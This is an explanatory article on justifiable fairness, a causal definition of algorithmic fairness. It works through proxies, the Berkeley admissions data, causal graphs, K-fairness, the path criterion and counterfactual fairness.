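# Justifiable fairness: letting sensitive attributes affect predictions only through admissible attributes

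## Background: discrimination through proxies, and causal graphs

Justifiable fairness is a definition of fairness for algorithms that make predictions about people, such as who will repay a loan or who should get a university place. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues introduced it in *Capuchin* (2019). Roughly, it allows a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, to influence a prediction only through attributes that someone has judged fair to use. "Influence" here means causal influence, not just correlation, so the definition relies on the theory of causal graphs.

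### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Fairness through unawareness, which means deleting the sensitive attribute from the data before training, fails to prevent discrimination because other attributes, called proxies, carry much of the same information. In the United States, zip code tends to predict race because of a history of segregation. Salimi and colleagues note that answers to personality tests can identify people with disabilities and that keywords in a résumé can reveal gender.

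A proxy can be a single attribute or a combination of several. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of browsing history, where a combination of features reveals a person's gender. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls a single feature linked to the sensitive attribute a "simple proxy" and a set of features jointly linked to it a "complex proxy". An analyst who checks attributes one at a time can miss a complex proxy.

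Discrimination through proxies can arise without anyone intending it. A learning algorithm is trained to reproduce the label, the outcome recorded in the training data. If past recruiters favoured men, the label correlates with sex, and therefore with proxies for sex. When the column for sex is removed, the algorithm gets its best fit by putting weight on those proxies. Amazon ran into this problem with an experimental system, trained on ten years of its recruiting data, that scored job applicants from one to five. Work began in 2014, and by 2015 the team had found that the system favoured men. Amazon edited it to ignore gender, but had no guarantee that it would not discriminate in other ways, and abandoned the project in 2017. Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data also makes it harder to find out later how the groups fared.

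Deleting the proxies too would discard some legitimate grounds for a decision, because much of what is useful to know about an applicant correlates with sex or race to some degree.

### The Berkeley admissions case

The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the fall of 1973. The university admitted 44.3% of its 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of its 4,321 female applicants. Officials who feared a lawsuit asked the statistician Peter Bickel to investigate. No lawsuit followed, although many accounts, including *Capuchin*'s, say that one did. The blog post *In 1973, UC Berkeley was sued for gender bias* (2022) debunks the story, despite its title.

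Bickel and two colleagues found that applicants' choice of department explained most of the gap. Each department made its own admission decisions, and women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments.

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
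|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Women had higher admission rates than men in four of the six departments, but their overall rate was 15 percentage points lower. Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. Freedman and colleagues recompute the overall rates with the same mix of departments for both sexes and get 39% for men and 43% for women.

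This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subpopulations. A group's overall admission rate is an average of the departmental rates, weighted by where members of that group applied, and the weights for men and women were very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) shows that no reversal can occur when the weights are equal.

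The two ways of reading the Berkeley figures correspond to two statistical measures of fairness. Write S for the sensitive attribute, with two values 0 and 1, and O for the algorithm's prediction, with O = 1 the favourable one. *Demographic parity* requires that both groups receive the favourable prediction at the same rate:

Pr(O = 1 | S = 1) = Pr(O = 1 | S = 0)

*Conditional statistical parity* requires equal rates only among people who share the same values **a** of a chosen set of admissible attributes **A**, and it requires this for every **a**:

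Pr(O = 1 | S = 1, **A** = **a**) = Pr(O = 1 | S = 0, **A** = **a**)

In the Berkeley case, the committees' decisions take the place of O, and department is the only admissible attribute. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) describes the case as one of strong demographic disparity that disappears after conditioning on department. This slightly overstates the result, because Department A admitted women at a rate 20 percentage points above men's. Still, the departmental figures show no consistent pattern against women.

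Even if every department had treated men and women exactly alike, that would not settle whether admissions were fair. Bickel and colleagues wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) quotes the passage and concludes that one can still judge the outcome unfair because of what lies behind the choice of department. A department whose advertising put women off could produce the same table as one that women simply found less interesting. According to *Fair Enough?* (2023), causal analysis can establish that the disparity runs through department choice, but not whether that channel is fair. Somebody has to make that judgement, and they first need to know which channels exist.

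### Causal graphs

A causal graph gives such an account. Each attribute is a point, and an arrow from one attribute to another means that the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop. Salimi and colleagues use a small example with five arrows and four attributes: gender (G), hobbies (H), the department applied to (D) and the admission decision (O).

| Arrow | Reason for it |
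|---|---|
| G → H | Gender can influence which hobbies people take up |
| G → D | Men and women apply to departments at different rates |
| H → D | Some departments attract certain hobbies; mathematics may attract chess players |
| H → O | The admissions office considers extracurricular activities |
| D → O | Departments decide separately and differ in how many they admit |

There is no arrow from gender to admission, because the office hides applicants' gender from the people who decide. Gender still affects admission through three *directed paths*, which are routes that follow the arrows: G → D → O, G → H → O, and G → H → D → O. An attribute in the middle of such a path, like department or hobbies, is a *mediator*. If department is an acceptable ground for a decision and hobbies are not, the problematic path is G → H → O, which is the only one that does not pass through department and which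 hiding gender does not block.

Hobbies affect both department and admission, so they are a *common cause* of the two. A common cause makes its effects correlated even if neither influences the other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake with a headache because drinking leads to both. Department is a *collider* on the route G → D ← H because both arrows point to it. Whether an attribute is a collider depends on the route; on G → D → O, department is a mediator.

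Data alone are not enough to determine the arrows in a causal graph. The structures C → Z → E and C ← Z → E imply exactly the same pattern of correlations, although Z is a mediator in the first and a common cause in the second. To measure the whole effect of C on E, an analyst must hold Z constant in the second case but must not do so in the first. The analyst therefore has to choose between the structures using knowledge of how the data were produced.

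### Observing a value and setting it

In the example, Pr(o | D = cs) is the observed rate at which the computer science department admits the people who apply to it. The rate at which it would admit people if someone assigned every applicant to computer science is written Pr(o | do(D = cs)). Such an assignment is an *intervention*, which sets an attribute's value from outside. Intervening on an attribute removes all the arrows that point into it and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

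The graph turns both questions into arithmetic. Each attribute depends only on the attributes with arrows into it, so the joint distribution splits into factors:

Pr(g, h, d, o) = Pr(o | d, h) Pr(d | g, h) Pr(h | g) Pr(g)

For the intervention, drop the factor for department, since gender and hobbies no longer determine it, and sum over all values of g and h:

Pr(o | do(D = cs)) = Σ Pr(o | cs, h) Pr(h | g) Pr(g)

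For the observation, that factor stays in and the whole sum is divided by the share of people who apply to computer science:

Pr(o | D = cs) = Σ Pr(o | cs, h) Pr(cs | g, h) Pr(h | g) Pr(g) / Pr(D = cs)

(The version printed in *Capuchin* leaves out the division.)

To illustrate the difference, suppose half of all applicants play chess, 80% of the players and 20% of the others apply to computer science, and the department admits 60% of players and 20% of others. Among those who actually apply, 80% are players, so the department admits 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. If everyone had to apply there, only half would be players and the rate would be 40%. The 12-point gap comes from who chooses the department, not from any effect of the department. For gender, the two questions have the same answer in this graph, because there is no arrow into gender for an intervention to cut.

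### Why conditioning on a collider misleads

Conditioning means looking only at cases that share some value, such as applicants to one department. Conditioning on a common cause removes the correlation it produces between its effects. For example, among people who drank the same amount, sleeping in one's clothes is not correlated with headaches. But conditioning on a collider creates an association between causes that had none.

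The statistician William Kruskal raised a serious example of this in the 1970s against Bickel's analysis of the Berkeley data. Suppose an applicant's state of residence affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Department is then a collider between sex and residence. Take a department that admits 60% of state residents and 20% of everyone else, regardless of sex. Half of all male applicants and half of all female applicants to the university are residents. Men apply to this department whether or not they are residents, but women apply only if they are. All of its female applicants and half of its male applicants are therefore residents, so sex and residence are correlated within the department although they are unrelated among applicants overall. The department admits 60% of the women and 40% of the men, and so appears to favour women.

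Conditional statistical parity can also hold despite real discrimination. If the same department discriminated by admitting resident women at 40% instead of 60%, its overall admission rates for men and women would be equal, and parity would hold. Conditioning on department therefore differs from fixing department by intervention, which would leave the mix of residents unchanged.

In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the case, allowing for such an unrecorded common cause. If sex has no direct effect on admission, two numbers for each department cannot add up to more than 1. The first is the share of all men who applied there and were admitted, or the same share for women, whichever is larger. The second is the corresponding number for those who applied there and were rejected. The data for the six largest departments satisfied this inequality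 in all of a million random draws from the paper's statistical model. Bhadane and colleagues conclude that fairness at Berkeley is "undecidable" from the available data, since processes with and without a direct effect of sex fit equally well. The inequality was almost certain to hold, because no department drew more than about a third of the applicants of either sex. With application shares like those in the table, the sum stays below one half whatever the committees decide.

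### Reading independence off a graph

Two groups of attributes X and Y are *conditionally independent* given a third group Z, written X ⫫ Y | Z, if knowing X adds no information about Y once Z is known. For example, headaches and sleeping in one's clothes are independent given the amount of alcohol drunk. In this notation, demographic parity is O ⫫ S, and conditional statistical parity is O ⫫ S | **A**.

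*d-separation* is a rule for finding such independences from the arrows alone. A route between two attributes can follow arrows in either direction. Conditioning on a mediator or a common cause along a route blocks it. A collider blocks a route unless we condition on the collider or one of its effects. If a set of attributes blocks every route between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given that set. In the admissions example, department and hobbies together d-separate gender from admission. Department alone does not, because conditioning on it leaves G → H → O open and also opens G → D ← H → O, where department is a collider.

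d-separation guarantees independence, but variables can also be independent without being d-separated if effects happen to cancel. *Faithfulness* is the assumption that every independence in the data reflects a d-separation in the graph. Bhadane and colleagues construct a small violation, which can be illustrated with admissions. Sex and department are each coded 0 or 1, and the office tosses a fair coin for each applicant. On heads it admits the applicant if the two codes match, and on tails if they differ. Every group in every department then has an admission rate of one half, so admission is independent of sex given department. Yet changing any applicant's sex, with the department and coin toss held fixed, would reverse the decision. An analyst who saw only the rates and assumed faithfulness would wrongly conclude that there is no arrow from sex to admission.

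The *Markov boundary* of an attribute is the smallest set of other attributes that, once known, makes all the rest uninformative about it. In the four-attribute example, the Markov boundary of admission consists of department and hobbies, so once both are known, an applicant's gender does not help predict the decision. If the office stopped considering hobbies, the boundary would shrink to department alone, and every directed path from gender to admission would run through department.

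## The definition of justifiable fairness

Justifiable fairness is defined by comparing an algorithm's predictions in hypothetical experiments. Each experiment intervenes to set everyone's sensitive attribute first to one value and then to the other, while holding certain other attributes fixed. If the predictions differ, the sensitive attribute influences them other than through the fixed attributes. *Interventional Fairness* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), the conference version of *Capuchin*, first defines fairness for one choice of fixed attributes and then requires it for many choices at once.

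### K-fairness

Choose any set **K** of recorded attributes that leaves out the sensitive attribute S and the prediction O. An algorithm is *K-fair* if, for every combination of values **k** that the attributes in **K** can take and for every possible prediction o,

Pr(O = o | do(**K** = **k**), do(S = 0)) = Pr(O = o | do(**K** = **k**), do(S = 1))

Attributes outside **K** stay free to respond to the change in S. In the admissions example, fixing department and changing gender lets hobbies change as they normally would with gender. Dropping the factors for gender and department from the joint distribution gives

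Pr(o | do(G = g), do(D = cs)) = Σ Pr(o | cs, h) Pr(h | g)

where the sum runs over hobbies h. Suppose, as before, that computer science admits 60% of chess players and 20% of other applicants, and suppose also that 70% of men and 30% of women play. If everyone had to apply to computer science, it would admit 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% of the men and 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32% of the women. The process is therefore not {D}-fair. If the experiment fixes hobbies as well, the sum disappears and leaves Pr(o | cs, h), which does not mention gender. The process is {D, H}-fair.

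### From K-fairness to justifiable fairness

To apply the definition, someone must first divide the recorded attributes other than S and O into a set **A** of admissible ones and a set **I** of inadmissible ones. The algorithm is *justifiably fair* if it is K-fair for every **K** that contains all of **A**. The same algorithm can therefore be justifiably fair under one division and not under another. The definition remains in use. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) restates it almost unchanged, except that it draws **K** only from the classifier's inputs.

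When department is the only admissible attribute, the admissions example has two sets to check, {D} and {D, H}. It fails the check for {D}, so it is not justifiably fair.

The definition requires every such set because any single choice can miss discrimination. Fixing too many attributes hides discrimination through proxies. Once the experiment fixes hobbies, gender can no longer influence admission through them, and only a direct arrow from gender to admission could produce a difference. An auditor who changed only the gender on an application would be running this kind of experiment, and would find nothing wrong with the admissions office in the example.

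Fixing too few attributes can hide discrimination that cancels out. Salimi and colleagues imagine a college where department A admits only qualified men and department B admits only qualified women. Half of all applicants are qualified, half apply to each department, and neither fact depends on gender. With nothing fixed, a man's chance of admission is one quarter, since he must be qualified and have applied to A, and a woman's chance is the same. (The paper gives one half for both, but the conclusion is the same.) With department fixed at A, half of the men would get in and none of the women would.

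The same masking can happen when the experiment already fixes an admissible attribute. Suppose every department admits only men who play chess and women who do not, and half of each sex plays. With department fixed, both sexes have a 50% admission rate. With hobby also fixed to chess, every man is admitted and no woman is.

With n inadmissible attributes, there are 2ⁿ sets to check (1,024 for ten attributes), and each set must be checked for every combination of values. The path criterion below avoids these checks when the causal graph is available.

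### The two extremes

When no attribute is admissible, **A** is empty and the algorithm must be K-fair for every **K**, including the empty set. Salimi and colleagues call this *interventional fairness* and consider it too strict for most uses, because it rules out nearly any effect of the sensitive attribute. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019) point out in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* that Berkeley's admissions would fail it just because gender affected which departments people applied to.

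Adding an attribute to **A** leaves fewer sets to check, so a longer list of admissible attributes makes the condition weaker. If all the attributes are admissible, only one set remains, and the condition forbids only a direct effect of S on the prediction. Any algorithm that does not take S as an input then passes, even if it discriminates through proxies, just as it would under fairness through unawareness. A claim that a model is justifiably fair therefore means little without the list of admissible attributes.

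Papers also use the names differently. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) uses "interventional fairness" for a weaker condition, in which the experiment fixes the admissible attributes and no others. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) likewise intervenes only on the sensitive and admissible attributes. The college that admits only qualified men to one department and only qualified women to the other would satisfy this weaker condition if no attribute were admissible. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives the original definition, but its formula for a hiring example covers only one of the four sets of attributes that the definition requires. The formula fixes both of the other attributes at once, and this is the only one of the four tests that cannot detect proxies.

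### The controlled direct effect

K-fairness uses a quantity from mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that separates the part of an effect that runs through a given mediator from the rest. The *controlled direct effect* is the effect that a cause would have if the mediator had the same fixed value for everyone, as *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* explains. For a yes-or-no prediction with **K** fixed at **k**, it is

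CDE(**k**) = Pr(O = 1 | do(**K** = **k**), do(S = 1)) − Pr(O = 1 | do(**K** = **k**), do(S = 0))

An algorithm is K-fair exactly when this difference is zero for every **k**. A zero at one value is not enough because, according to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, the controlled direct effect varies with the mediator's value when the cause and the mediator interact. In the college with opposite rules in its two departments, for example, the effect of being a man is +50 percentage points in department A and −50 in department B.

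"Direct" here means only that the effect does not run through the fixed attributes. In the chess example, gender has a controlled direct effect of 16 points on admission to computer science, even though the effect runs through hobbies and the graph has no arrow from gender to admission.

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) illustrate the controlled direct effect at Berkeley in everyday terms. They imagine that everyone must apply to the mathematics department, first stating "male" on the form and then "female". Changing the form would show whether the committee reacts to the stated sex, but it would miss the 16 points because it would not change anyone's hobbies. To detect influence through proxies, the intervention must change sex itself, early enough to change everything that sex normally affects.

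Under some conditions, we can compute the difference from observational data. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) uses a template graph which assumes, among other things, that the mediators and the outcome have no unrecorded common causes. In that graph, the controlled direct effect equals the observed difference between two groups with the same values of all other attributes. Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley analysis was that such a common cause might exist.

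### The path criterion

A causal graph can replace the long series of experiments. Under the *path criterion*, the algorithm is justifiably fair if every directed path from S to O passes through an admissible attribute. The proof starts with any set **K** that contains **A**, and any values **k**.

1. Setting **K** to **k** removes every arrow that points into an attribute in **K**.
2. Take any directed path from S to O in the original graph. It passes through an admissible attribute, and that attribute is in **K**. The path has lost its arrow into that attribute, so it is broken. This holds for every directed path, so none is left.
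3. Consider O and all the attributes that still lead to O along the remaining arrows. None of them has an arrow from S, because such an arrow would complete a directed path from S to O.
4. The distribution after the intervention is a product with one factor for each attribute that the experiment has not set. Each factor depends only on the attributes with arrows into it. Summing over the attributes that do not lead to O turns their factors into 1. The factors that remain do not contain the value of S, so the distribution of O is the same for S = 0 and S = 1.

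The algorithm is therefore K-fair. The same argument holds for any **K** that contains **A**, so the algorithm is justifiably fair. S and O may still be connected by a route such as S → X ← U → O, but on this route a change in S affects only X, which does not affect O.

In the admissions example, the path G → H → O does not pass through department, so the proof does not apply. If the office stopped considering hobbies, that path would disappear and the process would be justifiably fair.

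### Why the converse needs faithfulness

The converse is that a justifiably fair algorithm has no directed path from S to O that avoids the admissible attributes. Salimi and colleagues prove this in the appendix of *Capuchin*, assuming faithfulness. Suppose such a path exists, and let **K** contain every attribute that is not on the shortest one. This **K** includes all of **A**. After the intervention, S can affect O only along this path. Faithfulness then guarantees that O varies with S, so the algorithm is not K-fair. Faithfulness must hold for the distribution that the intervention produces, not only for the recorded data.

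Without faithfulness, the influence along such a path can cancel out, as in the earlier coin-toss example. Salimi and colleagues use a simpler version without departments, in which a college tosses a fair coin for each applicant, does not record the result, and admits the applicant if exactly one of gender and coin equals 1.

| Gender | Coin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Reject |
| 0 | 1 | Admit |
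| 1 | 0 | Admit |
| 1 | 1 | Reject |

The graph is G → O. Gender and the decision are the only recorded attributes, so the empty set is the only **K** to check. Half of the applicants get in whichever gender the experiment assigns, so the process is interventionally fair. But every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their gender had been different and the coin had landed the same way. Salimi and colleagues call this clearly unfair at the individual level. An applicant who learned how the coin had landed would have good reason to complain, even though every applicant had the same chance before the toss.

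If the college recorded the coin toss, the experiments could fix its value too. With the coin fixed at 1, everyone of gender 0 gets in and nobody of gender 1 does, so the process fails. Whether the process passes therefore depends on which attributes the data include, even though recording the toss doesn't change how the college treats its applicants.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation of opposite effects would be a remarkable coincidence. This is plausible for data that arise without anyone aiming at equal rates, but less convincing for a classifier trained to equalise rates between groups, because that training favours models in which opposite effects cancel. An analyst who infers from equal distributions that no forbidden path exists should therefore check how the model was built. This problem does not affect the path criterion, since its proof does not use faithfulness.

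### Two colleges

Salimi and colleagues compare two fictional colleges in which department is the only admissible attribute. Each has 100 male and 100 female applicants.

| | Men admitted / applied | Women admitted / applied |
|---|---|---|
| College I, department A | 16 / 20 (80%) | 16 / 80 (20%) |
| College I, department B | 16 / 80 (20%) | 16 / 20 (80%) |
| College I, total | 32 / 100 (32%) | 32 / 100 (32%) |
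| College II, department A | 10 / 10 (100%) | 40 / 50 (80%) |
| College II, department B | 40 / 90 (44%) | 10 / 50 (20%) |
| College II, total | 50 / 100 (50%) | 50 / 100 (50%) |

College I admits people based on their hobbies, and its graph is the one from the admissions example. Suppose for simplicity that hobbies match gender perfectly. If everyone were assigned to department A, the college would admit 80% of the men and 20% of the women, so it is not {D}-fair and therefore not justifiably fair. The overall admission rates are equal only because most applicants of each gender apply to the department that is less likely to admit that gender.

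College II admits every qualified applicant and rejects the rest. Half of the men and half of the women are qualified. Both gender and qualifications affect which department people choose, but gender has no effect on qualifications. All ten men who apply to department A are qualified, compared with 40 of the 50 women. The other 40 qualified men apply to department B together with all 50 unqualified men. If the college assigned everyone to department A, or everyone to B, half of each sex would be qualified and would get in:

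Pr(O = 1 | do(G = g), do(D = d)) = Σ Pr(O = 1 | d, q) Pr(q) = 1/2

where the sum runs over qualifications q. Fixing qualifications as well leaves a rule that does not mention gender, so the college passes on both sets and is justifiably fair. The higher rates for men within each department come from conditioning on a collider, since gender and qualifications both affect department. (The text of *Interventional Fairness* gives men's admission rate in department A as 0.2, and Salimi and colleagues repeat this in the shorter article. The paper's own table shows that it is 1.0.)

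Neither of the two statistical measures from the Berkeley case distinguishes these colleges. Demographic parity holds in both, and conditional statistical parity, with department as the admissible attribute, fails in both.

The counts are not enough to distinguish the two colleges either. Suppose that College I also admitted people purely on qualifications, and that 32 of its men and 32 of its women were qualified. If 16 qualified and 4 unqualified men applied to department A, and 16 qualified and 64 unqualified men applied to department B, the men's figures would be exactly those in the table. The women's figures would match too if they applied in the same numbers with the departments swapped. College I would then be justifiably fair with the same counts. Conversely, committees that looked only at sex and drew lots could produce College II's figures. Salimi and colleagues reach the right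 verdicts because they say how each college makes its decisions. Someone with only the admissions table would need to learn this some other way.

### What the criterion permits

College II uses qualifications although nobody has labelled them admissible. This is allowed because gender does not affect them, so no path from gender runs through them. Salimi and colleagues' two-way division would count them as inadmissible. Zheng and colleagues put such attributes in a separate class, the *additional* attributes **W**, which can be used freely. Qualifications belong in this class only if gender really does not affect them. If men had better access to test preparation, gender would affect admission through test scores, and someone would have to decide whether test scores are admissible.

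The criterion also allows a path that contains an inadmissible attribute, as long as the path also contains an admissible one. The inadmissible attribute can come before the admissible one, as hobbies do on G → H → D → O. If more men than women play chess and chess players prefer mathematics, the resulting difference in admissions counts as fair, even though it arises through hobbies, which the college is not allowed to use.

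An inadmissible attribute can also come after an admissible one. Suppose an employer treats degree subject as admissible and membership of a computing society as inadmissible, but still favours members. If sex affects membership only through degree subject, the path is sex → subject → membership → hiring, and the employer passes. If the society also made women feel unwelcome, a second path, sex → membership → hiring, would contain no admissible attribute, and the employer would fail.

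Some descriptions of the definition suggest a stricter rule. In the introduction to *Capuchin*, Salimi and colleagues write that their method removes influence "through any causal pathway that includes inadmissible attributes". This would forbid both G → H → D → O and the path through subject and membership, although their own theorem allows them. Zheng and colleagues state another sufficient condition. If every arrow into the label comes from an admissible or an additional attribute, a classifier that closely reproduces the data is justifiably fair. The employer who favours society members violates this condition but satisfies the path criterion, so failing the stricter condition does not prove that a system is unfair.

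The labels attach to attributes rather than paths, so they cannot express some distinctions. A college might accept that men and women prefer different departments, but object when the preference arises from hobbies that society steers them towards. It would want to allow G → D → O but forbid G → H → D → O. No labelling achieves this, because both paths are allowed if department is admissible, and both are forbidden if neither department nor hobbies are admissible. The college would need a definition that judges each path separately.

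### Can anyone intervene on race or sex?

The formula for K-fairness contains do(S = 0) and do(S = 1), and people dispute whether these expressions mean anything when S is race or sex. One objection is that nobody can intervene on these attributes in practice. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation", and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes how critics use it to exclude race and gender from possible causes. The usual reply is that an intervention need not be feasible. For example, researchers may not force people to smoke, but they estimate the effects of smoking by comparing smokers with similar non-smokers.

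Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object on conceptual grounds. Causal graphs assume *modularity*, which means that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that one could change without changing the others. They argue that this assumption fails for social categories, using religion as an example. A graph might show "Catholic" as a cause of going to Sunday Mass and of believing in papal infallibility. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if Catholics in general had no Mass and no Pope, it is unclear what "Catholic" would refer to. These practices partly *constitute* the category, as hydrogen and oxygen atoms constitute a water molecule, rather than being separate effects of it.

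Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same claim about sex. In their view, the social status of sex consists partly in more men than women applying to study mathematics and in people associating mathematics with men. To support this, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. The officer would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but would not be discriminating in the sense that worries us about sex. Sex is different because many kinds of social arrangements depend on it. A graph that shows these arrangements as mere effects that an experiment can remove while "sex" stays the same leaves out what makes the treatment discriminatory.

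If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the experiments behind justifiable fairness become hard to interpret. Sex would mean something different in a society that assigned men and women to the same departments, so the treatment of women there might not tell us whether admissions are fair in ours. The division of attributes would also be doubtful, because it assumes that sex influences admissible attributes, and department choice might instead be part of sex.

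*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this the modularity problem and reviews several attempts to solve it. Its main example is the audit study, in which researchers send employers résumés that are identical except for the name. In a well-known study, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

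Greiner and Rubin propose studying the *perception* of race instead of race itself, since an experimenter can change what an employer believes about an applicant. Mossé and colleagues reply that the same problem arises for perception, because how one perceives someone's race is bound up with how one perceives their name and education. Justifiable fairness raises a further difficulty, because changing a perception at the moment of decision does not alter the applicant's hobbies, and so cannot reveal influence through proxies such as these.

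Weinberger suggests that names and similar features are *signals* of race, meaning that race causes them but they are not part of what race is. The experimenter can then vary a signal without varying race. Mossé and colleagues reply that every troublesome attribute, including education and social position, would have to be a signal. Race would then be little more than appearance and ancestry, which is the view the critics reject.

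Sen and Wasow treat race as a bundle of components, some of which an experimenter can change. Mossé and colleagues develop this idea with two causal models at different levels of detail. They compare race to a colour. If a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object, we can say it did so because the object was red or because it was crimson. "Red" and "crimson" do not belong in the same causal graph, since nobody can change them independently, but each can appear in its own graph. Similarly, race can appear in a high-level model and its components, such as ancestry, name and neighbourhood, in a low-level one. Changing race means changing some of its components, and modularity only has to hold within each model.

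This works well if all the ways of changing race have roughly the same effect, which Mossé and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé might affect callbacks differently from changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. They regard it as largely an empirical question whether the effects are similar enough for race to count as one cause, and they leave the choice of which changes matter to moral judgement.

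The US Supreme Court faced such a choice in *Bostock*, where an employer had fired a gay man for his sexual orientation. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. In the terms of K-fairness, both sides fix sexual orientation and change sex, but the majority records orientation as "attracted to men" and the dissenters record it as "attracted to the same sex". The employer fails the experiment with the first attribute and passes it with the second, and the formula doesn't determine which attribute to use.

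A more radical response is to give up interventions. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses *backtracking* counterfactuals, which keep all the causal mechanisms intact and trace a hypothetical change back to different earlier circumstances. This avoids assuming modularity, but K-fairness is defined in terms of interventions, so this approach needs a new definition.

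How much the objection matters in practice depends on the algorithm's inputs. If they are all admissible, every experiment in the definition holds them fixed, so the prediction cannot change, whatever do(S = 1) means. Such an algorithm satisfies the definition even if Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, though they could still dispute that its inputs should count as admissible. If the algorithm also uses an inadmissible attribute, such as hobbies, whether it satisfies the definition depends on how hobbies would change if someone's sex were different, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that this question has a clear answer.

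## How it differs from other fairness definitions, and when each fits

Justifiable fairness is one of several causal definitions of fairness, and a decision rule can satisfy one but not another. The definitions differ mainly in which influences of the sensitive attribute they forbid and how much an analyst must know to apply them.

### Two admission rules

Suppose 70% of men and 30% of women applying to a college choose department A, and the rest choose department B. Among these applicants, 80% of men and 20% of women have a certain hobby. Hobby and department are independent given gender, so the causal graph has no arrow from hobby to department. Department is admissible, but hobby is not.

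Rule 1 admits 60% of applicants to A and 20% of applicants to B. Rule 2 uses the same rates but adds 10 percentage points for applicants with the hobby.

| | Men admitted | Women admitted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, everyone chooses a department | 48% | 32% | 16 |
| Rule 1, everyone must apply to A | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Rule 2, everyone chooses a department | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Rule 2, everyone must apply to A | 68% | 62% | 6 |

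Rule 1 is justifiably fair despite the 16-point gap, because gender affects admission only through department. Rule 2 is not justifiably fair, because even with department fixed, men gain 0.8 × 10 = 8 points from the hobby and women gain 2, which leaves a 6-point gap in either department.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Write O(s) for the prediction that a person would receive if S were s and everything that S does not affect stayed as it is. *Counterfactual fairness* requires, for all recorded values **x**, all groups s and s′ and every prediction o,

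Pr(O(s) = o | **X** = **x**, S = s) = Pr(O(s′) = o | **X** = **x**, S = s)

Both sides describe the same people, those who actually have the values **x** and s. To calculate the right-hand side, an analyst infers these people's unrecorded background characteristics from their recorded data, changes S to s′, and then works out what would follow.

Counterfactual fairness has no admissible attributes, so it counts the effect of gender through department as unfair, and both rule 1 and rule 2 fail it. Under rule 1, a man who applied to department A has a 60% chance of admission. If he had been a woman, he might have applied to B instead, where the chance is 20%. Only 30% of women choose A, so at most three in seven of the men who chose A would still have chosen it as women. Their average chance as women would then be 3/7 × 60% + 4/7 × 20%, or about 37%. If none of them would have chosen A, it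 would be 20%.

The data cannot show whether the right figure is 37%, 20% or something in between, because nobody applies both as a man and as a woman. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even experimental data, and advise treating any such model as provisional.

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only attributes that the sensitive attribute S does not affect. This requires little causal knowledge, but there may be no such attributes. An analyst can instead assume an unrecorded characteristic that S does not affect and estimate it from the recorded ones, or assume exact equations and use the part of each attribute that S does not explain. Kusner and colleagues tried both approaches on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. They assumed that race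 and sex affected both inputs, so they could use neither directly. The typical error was 0.929 with an estimated characteristic called "knowledge" and 0.918 with the unexplained parts of the inputs. It was 0.894 for a model that used the earlier grades and exam directly, and 0.873 for one that also used race and sex.

Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when S shares no causes with the other attributes, which is a common condition. Averaging the equation over everyone in group s gives that group's actual rate of favourable predictions on the left side and the rate it would have had as group s′ on the right. Under this condition, the right side equals the actual rate in group s′, so the two groups have equal rates. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, proves that counterfactual fairness implies parity and that a trivial modification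 makes any algorithm with parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence.

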